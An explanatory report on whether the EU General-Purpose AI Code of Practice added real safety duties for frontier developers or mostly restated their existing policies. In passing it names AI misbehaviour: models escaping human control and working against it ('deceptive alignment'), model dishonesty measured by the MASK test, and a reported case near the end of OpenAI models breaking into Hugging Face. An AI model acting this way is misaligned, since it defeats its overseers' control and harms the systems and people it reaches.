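# Whether the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice changed frontier developers' safety practices

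## What the Code requires and what companies had already promised

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

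The longest chapter of the Code deals with severe risks from the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed it, and all five already had their own safety policies when they signed. So people disagree about whether the Code gave these companies real new duties or mostly wrote down what they were already doing.

### The AI Act's rules for models

The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. *Article 53* applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build products on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish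 a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. For models that carry it, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties. Providers must:

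- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough, which risks are acceptable, or how many days count as undue delay. The Code exists largely to fill those gaps.

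The computing power used to train a model is the main test of whether it falls under Article 55. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can amend that figure, and the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted it to. In a statement accompanying the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote in April 2026 that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The threshold matters more for smaller developers than for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google,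 whose leading models would count as systemic-risk models under any plausible figure.

### Three chapters and ten commitments

Two of the Code's three chapters correspond to Article 53. Under the Transparency chapter, a company is expected to complete a standard documentation form for each model and keep it for at least ten years. The Copyright chapter covers matters such as respecting websites' machine-readable opt-outs from data collection and handling complaints from rights holders. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises both chapters.

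The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only systemic-risk models. It contains ten commitments:

1. A signatory adopts a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Framework must include estimates of when the company will have a model that passes the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.
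2. The signatory identifies the systemic risks of each model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, modelling how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. After release it keeps monitoring the model and, with some exceptions, gives independent external evaluators free access to it.
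4. It defines in advance what level of risk is acceptable, using measurable risk tiers for the four compulsory risks. It goes ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable with a safety margin, and otherwise restricts, withholds or withdraws the model as necessary.
5. It puts safety mitigations in place, such as filters on inputs and outputs or staged access, and makes them robust enough to withstand people who try to get around them.
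6. It protects the model against theft and unauthorised access, and states which attackers its security is meant to stop. A model less capable than one that anyone can already download is exempt.
7. Before it places a model on the market, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards, with a detailed justification for going ahead. For its most capable models it generally updates the report at least every six months.
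8. It assigns responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, from the board down, and provides the staff, money and computing power to go with it.
9. It reports serious incidents within fixed periods after it learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.
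10. It keeps records of all this, and publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

Much of the chapter depends on the words "appropriate" and "state of the art", which leave much to judgement. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and governance beyond that. The standard therefore changes over time, partly with the industry's own practices. Some commitments also needed further interpretation after companies had signed them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), issued by its publications office in October 2026, contains a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibilities under the eighth commitment.

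### What signing does in law

Signing the Code and keeping to it is a recognised way for a company to argue that it complies with the Act, though the Commission can reject the argument. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard comes out. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act unless someone shows otherwise, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. Accounts of the Code often wrongly credit signatories with this "presumption of conformity".

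The EU AI Act's *Article 56* governs codes of practice and requires a published assessment of whether a code is adequate. The Commission gave a favourable opinion of the General-Purpose AI Code on 1 August 2025, as CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Article 56 also allows the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". Neither a favourable assessment nor this approval makes a code a harmonised standard.

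The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes an enforcement policy that gives signatories practical benefits. For companies that adhere to the Code, the Commission focuses on checking their adherence. Other companies must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses the benefits for those it leaves out. It can also withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office promised to be lenient at the start by treating signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

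The Code has no penalties of its own, but the Commission can fine companies that breach the Act up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

A developer that never signed the Code would still have to meet every obligation in Article 55 of the Act, so signatories would have had to do some of what they have done since August 2025 anyway, in some form. The Code's contribution is the difference between complying with the Act through the Code and complying another way, which is smaller than the difference between having the Act and having no law.

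### The timetable and the signatories

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, which the drafters missed by ten weeks. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after publication, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs gave as examples of the models they had in mind. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

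For a year, then, companies had binding duties, but no regulator could fine them for a breach. During that year, the AI Office received information from them and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks into the enforcement period. If a signatory changed anything before August 2026, it did so without an immediate threat of penalties, though it knew they would become possible that month.

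As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. Among them are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The other twelve are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not listed, but this does not show that they refused to sign.

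The safety chapter has little practical effect on many of the 21 signatories, because they are small or specialised developers with no systemic-risk model. The signatories that matter most for judging its effect are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI.

### What the companies had promised by July 2025

Most of the large developers had made public safety promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, which no government had the power to enforce. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation. Each also promised not to develop or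 deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed to assign internal responsibility for the commitments and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in assessing risks.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published voluntary safety policies before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there continued what they were already doing. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. The three older policies were the most developed, and each had been revised at least once by the time the Code came out.

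| Company | Policy in force on 10 July 2025 | Risks with defined tiers | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Company leadership, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group |
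| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 2 (February 2025) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; deceptive alignment (a model working against human control) | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |

Under all three policies, the company defined dangerous levels of capability, tested its models for them, and tied stronger safeguards to each level. Anthropic's policy had already affected at least one release. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with CBRN weapons.

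None of the three had a tier for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had made persuasion a tracked category in the first version of its policy, in December 2023, but removed it in April 2025. Each policy also allowed the company to do less if competitors did not take similar precautions, and each company could rewrite its policy at any time.

Companies were inconsistent about disclosure and outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic usually published a "system card", a report on a model's tests and safeguards, when they released a major model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. External evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute tested some models before release, on terms they agreed with each company. No company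 reported regularly to a regulator with powers over its models.

July 2025 is the natural baseline for measuring what changed, but a comparison that starts there may understate the Code's influence. Drafting took nine months and included several rounds of feedback from the companies. All three policies in the table date from that period, and some of their content may already reflect what the companies expected the Code to require. The drafters could also read the companies' policies and borrow from them.

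### Four kinds of change

The question of whether the Code changed safety practices can mean at least four things, and the evidence for each differs in quality.

- A change in written policy is a new or revised document, such as a Safety and Security Framework that covers a risk the old policy left out. This is the easiest kind to check, because many of the documents are public and the Code requires a changelog with every update of a Framework.
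- A change in internal work means different tests, tighter security, or staff with new responsibilities. Outsiders see only part of this, mostly through system cards and the companies' own descriptions.
- A change in what outsiders are told can concern the public or the regulator, and the two can diverge widely. The AI Office receives Model Reports with almost no redactions and must keep them confidential, while the public may get a summary.
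- A change in decisions about models would be a release that a company delayed, restricted or cancelled and would otherwise have carried out as planned. For safety this matters most, and it is the hardest to establish, since companies seldom explain such decisions in full and usually have several reasons for them.

A company can rewrite its policy to match the Code's headings without changing the tests its engineers run. It can also start sending the AI Office far more information than it ever disclosed before and still release every model on schedule. Evidence of one kind of change is therefore weak evidence of the others, and a new document in particular is little help in judging whether a company would hold back a model.

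## The case that the Code mostly writes down existing practice

A company with a mature safety policy in July 2025 would have found most of the Code familiar. If the drafters mainly organised such companies' existing practices under ten headings, then signing committed those companies to little more than paperwork. The first evidence for this view is how the Code was written.

### The companies' part in the drafting

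In September 2024, before the Code had a first draft, the technology trade association CCIA (2024) urged the drafters to align it with existing and emerging international approaches wherever the Act left room. It also wanted model providers to be closely involved in deciding how detailed the requirements should be.

Every participant could comment on the drafts, but the Commission also invited providers to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this was because providers were the Code's "main addressees". The first workshop took place in October 2024, and the fourth was scheduled for late March 2025.

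Campaigners thought this gave the companies too much influence. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* on an investigation by two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 15 US companies had attended the provider workshops, while civil society groups and small businesses were mostly limited to upvoting questions with emojis in an online tool. A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part. Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had also been given bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Their article is an opinion piece arguing for a stricter Code, but Nemitz had been a director at the Commission.

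Nobody disputes that the workshops took place, and they make it plausible that the text moved towards what companies were already doing. But if companies did press for weaker rules, as the watchdogs claim, at least some of the drafts probably asked for more than they were doing, because companies have little reason to lobby against requirements that they already meet and are happy to be held to. The only way to tell how many of those extra requirements survived is to look at the final text.

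### Who defines the state of the art

Many of the Code's requirements set a standard without specifying which methods meet it. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate their models, model how harm could occur and estimate its likelihood. The leading companies employ many of the people who develop such methods and have the fullest access to the models. According to this argument, the state of the art is in practice whatever Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are doing, so those companies meet the standard by definition.

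The Code's wording does not quite support the claim that it mostly writes down existing practice, because it treats the state of the art as going beyond the best practice that providers accept. METR (2025), an external evaluator, reads the first commitment as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practice. The Code holds safety mitigations to a looser standard, that they be "appropriate". Its glossary, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, allows best practice to count as appropriate, although a recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art.

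Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, make the fullest argument against leaving the standard to the companies. They think researchers, civil society and independent experts should all be able to advance the state of the art, and that a method should count as state of the art only if it is feasible, proportionate and open to independent scrutiny. The Future Society, the think tank that co-wrote the memo, recommends in a 2026 summary of the same title that the AI Office issue guidance and keep a register of current methods.

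But Eder and colleagues also say that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine the state of the art or how to settle competing claims about it. They were still proposing a procedure in April 2026, nine months after the Code came out. Without one, each company makes the first judgement of what counts as state of the art. It must record why it chose a particular method, and shows the AI Office that record only on request.

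The argument seems right about who makes the initial decision, but too strong as a description of what the Code requires. It also applies only to the leading companies, because if Anthropic's methods set the standard, a signatory with weaker methods has to change them.

### Limits that each company sets for itself

The Code does not define how much risk is acceptable. As Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site, noted shortly after the Code was published, providers judge risks against "their own pre-determined acceptance criteria". A signatory must describe and justify these criteria in its Framework, but its risk estimates can be as coarse as "moderate" or "critical", and its safety margin only has to be "appropriate". This is probably the best argument that little changed, because it concerns the most important decision, whether to release a model. On the face of it, a company can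 carry its existing thresholds into its Framework and release the same models it would have released without the Code.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 shows how permissive a company's own limits can be. According to the Future of Life Institute, it contains two numerical limits. An xAI model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass. The institute also found that neither limit was linked to a specific threat scenario or safeguard.

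The Code lets a company treat a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 as a "safe reference model" if the company knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a new model scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant tests and raises no new concerns about a risk, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the same holds for every risk, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. The Code therefore treats the level of risk in July 2025 as broadly acceptable unless there is reason to think otherwise. These exemptions are of limited use for a company's flagship models, which are usually more capable than their predecessors.

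However, the Code requires companies to set measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks, define them by the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. xAI's two limits would not be enough by themselves because they measure how a model behaves, not what it can do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds do concern capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute describes them as mostly qualitative, with no clear link to specific tests. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons.

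How much this part of the Code adds therefore depends on how the AI Office interprets the word "measurable". It adds little if the Office accepts companies' old thresholds with a list of tests attached, but almost every company would have to revise its thresholds if the Office requires numbers.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic explained signing

On 11 July 2025, the day after the Code was published, OpenAI announced that it would sign. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* says that signing "reinforces many of the industry-leading safety and transparency measures we have pioneered". It lists the Preparedness Framework, system cards, a network of outside testers and the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Some of these closely match the Code's requirements. For example, every Model Report must include a specification of how the company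 intends its model to operate, which is similar to the Model Spec. In an update to its 2024 post *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, OpenAI added that it had taken part in drawing up the Code, and that its work had informed a Code "based on industry best practices".

When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, it similarly wrote that the Code's mandatory frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". It also stressed flexibility and described the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as having a critical role in establishing common safety practices and evaluation standards. That fits the argument that companies expected to define the state of the art themselves. But Anthropic also wrote that the industry was "still developing best practices" for assessing the risks in the Code, which suggests that for some of those risks there was little existing practice to write down.

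Both companies had an interest in describing the Code this way. It made them look as if they had been ahead of the law, and it reassured customers that nothing would be disrupted. Neither company said in its announcement what it would have to change. The announcements are reasonable evidence that the companies did not expect signing to be a great burden, but much weaker evidence that the Code contained nothing new for them. Both later wrote separate compliance documents, so their existing policies were apparently not enough for compliance.

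### Comparing the Code with company policies

Two projects have compared the Code with companies' documents measure by measure. The earlier one, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., 2025), uses the third draft of the Code, from March 2025. For each measure in the draft's safety section, it collects passages on the same subject from public documents such as safety policies and model cards. The documents come from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, at least five companies had relevant passages.

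The mapping by Stelling and colleagues is the best single piece of evidence for the view that the Code follows existing practice, particularly because they finished their search before any company had signed. They said that the mapping did not indicate legal compliance, and they took no position on the quality of the Code or the policies. A passage can also be relevant to a measure while promising much less than the measure requires. The finding shows that companies had written about most of the Code's subjects, but not that they were already doing what the Code asks.

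The final text differs from the one they used. The third draft had 16 safety commitments and the final Code has ten, partly because the drafters merged some. Some duties also became weaker. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks, but the final Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Changes like this would tend to bring the Code closer to existing practice.

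The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the other comparison in December 2025, with the winter edition of its AI Safety Index. Its tables set the final Code beside the policies of eight companies. Three of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no public safety framework at all. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, which have all signed the Code, are not in the tables. For the other five companies, the match varies a good deal from one measure to the next:

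| What the Code asks for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling how harm could come about | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Biological and chemical weapons only |
| Measurable risk tiers | Mostly qualitative | Mostly qualitative | Mostly qualitative | Qualitative | Two numerical limits |
| Oversight by the board or an independent body | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Internal councils | Unspecified leadership team | None named |
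| Assurance that risk management is adequate | Audits of security | Audits of security | Mentioned only as an example | None | None |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | Anonymous channels, ban on retaliation | Internal reporting policy | None in the framework | None in the framework | Reports to government agencies |

Risk modelling is one of the closest matches. Under Measure 3.3, a signatory should work out the pathways by which a model could cause a systemic harm, a process most companies call threat modelling. As the Future of Life Institute describes the policies, Anthropic maps actors, attack routes and harms when it assesses a model's capabilities, and does similar work when it designs safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm", and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models. Google DeepMind requires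 an analysis of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. Meta checks whether a model could uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. xAI has identified five critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons that its models should not help with, but has not combined them into full scenarios.

The Code mainly adds breadth and disclosure. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not name their methods or set out complete risk models in their policies. Under the Code, a signatory must use state-of-the-art methods, apply them to every systemic risk it identifies, including manipulation and loss of control, and describe the results in its Model Report. For a team that already modelled bioweapons risks, this looks like more of the same work, which the AI Office will now also read.

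Assurance is a very different case. Measure 8.1 requires a company to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another suitable independent body, that its processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. The Future of Life Institute summarises this as a duty to appoint a person such as a chief audit executive, backed by an internal audit team. The Code is a little more lenient, because it presumes that a company with such an arrangement meets the measure but also allows other arrangements.

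Even so, few companies had anything like it. Anthropic and OpenAI both called for security audits, but these check whether a model is hard to steal, not whether the company would notice that the model can help someone build a weapon. The closest precedent comes from only one of the eight companies. A different part of Anthropic's policy commits it to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed its own procedures.

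The pattern in these two examples seems to hold more widely. There are many precedents for the Code's measures on technical work that safety teams were already doing, such as testing models, filtering outputs and training models to refuse dangerous requests, but fewer for its measures on letting somebody check that work. For instance, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body if a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk.

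### From a precedent to a practice

A serious weakness in this view is that both comparisons drew their precedents from across companies. Nearly every measure has a precedent somewhere, but neither comparison shows that a typical signatory already had the whole set. Anthropic had the yearly outside review, OpenAI had a board committee that could reverse management's decisions, and Google DeepMind had linked its thresholds to a published scale of security levels. A Code that combined the best practices of each company would require all of them to do more, even though it would look familiar to them.

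The later comparison also includes policies issued after the Code. Of the five in the institute's tables, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's predate the Code's publication on 10 July 2025. Meta's version came four days later, xAI's in August and Google DeepMind's in September. Google DeepMind's September version covers harmful manipulation, which the version in force in July did not. Counting that as a precedent would risk treating a possible effect of the Code as proof that the Code was unnecessary. Stelling and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, although companies had seen two drafts by the time the third appeared.

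Both comparisons also rely on what companies wrote, and there is reason to doubt that companies always did what they wrote. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the results of that winter index, in which an expert panel convened by the institute graded the eight companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the panel's next round, called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. These are the judgements of a panel that an advocacy group chose, and they do not establish that a company broke a particular promise. But they are enough to make "existing promises" a more accurate name than "existing practice" for what is in the policies.

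Those promises also changed. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The Code still prohibits signatories from proceeding with a model if they have judged its risks unacceptable. A rule that only repeated what companies were promising in July 2025 could therefore, a year later, require more than they would have promised voluntarily.

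## The case that the Code added real duties

People who think the Code changed something make two different claims. One is that it is stricter than what companies were doing before. The other is that it adds legal force, because companies could drop their own promises whenever they liked, but a regulator can now check whether they do what the Code requires. Someone who holds only the second view can accept most of the evidence that the Code recorded existing practice.

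### Stricter content

In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published two days after the Code came out, Henry Papadatos argued that the Code added real duties. Papadatos, who had given feedback on the drafts, found something new at almost every stage, from identifying risks to reporting incidents. Later that month, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, similarly concluded that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" (CSET, 2025).

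Papadatos lists eight main additions, and CSET names most of them too:

- Every signatory must assess the same four risks, whereas companies used to choose their own.
- It must model how each risk could lead to harm.
- It must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, where most companies had only compared test results with capability thresholds.
- It must fix its risk tiers in advance, so that it does not decide what is acceptable just as it is about to release a model.
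- It must have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to its own tests.
- It must state a security goal that names the attackers its security should stop.
- It must report serious incidents to the authorities by fixed deadlines.
- It must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports.

Two of these duties are weaker in the Code than on the list. Papadatos quotes the sentence on external evaluators only up to the word "unless". The full text, which one of the vice-chairs reproduces in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, exempts models no riskier than a reference model, and companies that searched early but could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code also requires summaries only where necessary, and CSET, which otherwise praises the chapter, complains that it therefore offers little transparency.

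The claim about risk categories is better supported. Papadatos pointed out that no company's framework fully covered all four. Anthropic's did not address manipulation and did not fully cover cyberattacks, and Meta's left out loss of control. Risk modelling is a more doubtful addition because company policies already included some of it.

Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' safety frameworks, gave a more selective account in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), which compared each commitment with what companies were already doing. Campos thought some commitments would change little. The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable were close to existing practice, except for the requirement that thresholds be measurable, and the Code does not require any particular safety mitigation.

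On risk modelling, Campos said that companies refer to bioweapons or cyberattacks in general terms but, apart from Meta, almost never publish even a ten-line description of a scenario they have in mind. Outsiders therefore find it hard to argue that a threshold is in the wrong place. Campos also expected a good deal from risk estimates, which some companies probably made privately but none published, and from incident reports, of which there were hardly any.

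Campos was most surprised by the change in who is responsible for risk inside a company. Under the Code, some executives own the risks, another monitors how the company manages them, and an audit function checks the whole arrangement. Banks and airlines work this way, but few AI companies did before the Code. The European Commission's October 2026 report on this commitment also relates the commitment's measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. So the existing practice that this part of the Code writes down comes mostly from other industries.

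SaferAI works on risk modelling and risk estimation, so Campos has an interest in both becoming compulsory. But Campos also strongly supported the Code, so the expectation that parts of it would change little carries some weight.

CSET infers from evidence about the industry as a whole that the chapter is more rigorous than current *best* practice. It cites assessments in which companies had almost never defined how much risk they would accept, and a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. The testing finding does not support CSET's inference, because the leading developers could all be among the firms that do test. The finding about acceptable risk is better evidence because it applies to nearly every company.

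CSET also emphasizes tiers that a company sets in advance, because they stop it from adjusting its risk tolerance shortly before a release. Under the Code, a signatory must have an approved Framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but it can update the Framework afterwards. It must then record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company can therefore still move an inconvenient threshold, and how much the duty to explain the change in writing restrains it depends on what the AI Office does with the explanation.

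The nine chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces alongside the text. They were judging their own work against other frameworks, and the statement does not specify what Anthropic or Google would have to do differently. The chairs also described the Code as only one part of a wider system. They wrote that for this system to succeed, the Commission would have to review the chapter regularly (every two years, for example), hire many more experts, and set up a unit to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

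### A promise that a regulator can inspect

*From Code to Compliance* (2025), a policy brief by Prović and Lisa Soder for the think tank interface, emphasizes the Code's legal status more than its content. Prović works at the AI Office, though the brief gives the authors' own views.

The brief compares the Code with the Seoul commitments, the G7's principles for advanced AI and similar documents. All of them call for much the same things, such as a risk management process, model evaluations, cybersecurity and some outside scrutiny. Prović and Soder conclude that the differences lie "not in the what, but in the how". The Code is more specific about what a company must test, when, and how it must document the results. Companies can also use it to comply with a law that the Commission can enforce. On substance, their position is close to the view that the Code mostly restates what companies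 had already agreed to.

Their argument depends on voluntary promises being unreliable, and there is decent evidence that they are. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model. Campos recalled that companies that signed commitments at the White House in 2023 set up addresses for reporting vulnerabilities, but when someone later tested the addresses, almost none of the companies fixed the problems.

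Anthropic, for example, changed a promise shortly before it had to keep it. According to Campos, about ten days before the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it redefined its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered insider threats. Anthropic said it had revised its view of the risk. Campos suspected that protecting against insiders had also proved harder than expected, but thought it better to change a commitment openly than to break it.

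The Code would have made this change harder. A signatory's security goal must cover insider threats, so Anthropic could not simply have left them out and still followed the Code. Where the Code lets companies set their own threshold, Anthropic could have made a similar change by updating its Framework and giving its reasons.

Campos also reported that company representatives treated the Code as a much higher priority than the Seoul commitments or any other voluntary promise. This account is second-hand and comes from an unknown number of conversations, but it is some of the more direct evidence on the question because it concerns how companies behaved rather than how the documents compare.

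Much of the legal force that supporters attribute to the Code comes from the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act still applies to a company that withdraws its signature from the Code. The Code adds detail that makes it easier to check whether a company has met its duty. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "assess and mitigate" a risk, but could easily establish that it sent no Model Report, or that it reported a death after 30 days instead of ten.

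According to the Code's statement of objectives, as Zacherl reproduces it, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission can accept that a company has followed the Code and still find that it has breached the Act. Papadatos and CSET both make the common mistake of saying that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", which understates the Commission's freedom.

### The conditions for enforcement

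Prović and Soder write that the Code's success will depend on "the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it". The AI Office needs people who can scrutinise complex systems built by much richer organisations, and the Commission's backing when the US government or the companies push back. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed the Code, calling it a compromise and a first level of protection, but also worried about its implementation.

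*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers the AI Office has had since August 2026. The Office can impose fines, demand documents and information, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures, and require a company to take a model off the market. According to Mätzler, the Office's first formal requests for information asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55.

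The AI Office's capacity looks more doubtful. The chairs had wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, with 200 working on the Act altogether. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 a few days before its enforcement powers took effect. The two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the gap is large.

The evidence on the EU's political will to enforce its rules is mixed. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU would keep enforcing them despite the US government's opposition to international regulation of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports her statement alongside criticism within the EU that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. Benifei had already complained that the EU learned from a company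 blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and had urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### What supporters concede

Papadatos and CSET both acknowledge that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody knows how to set a comparable figure for most AI risks, and Papadatos does not blame the drafters for leaving it out. But letting companies set their own limits also limits the argument from legal force, because the regulator is mainly enforcing each company's judgement unless it is willing to find the company's limit unjustified.

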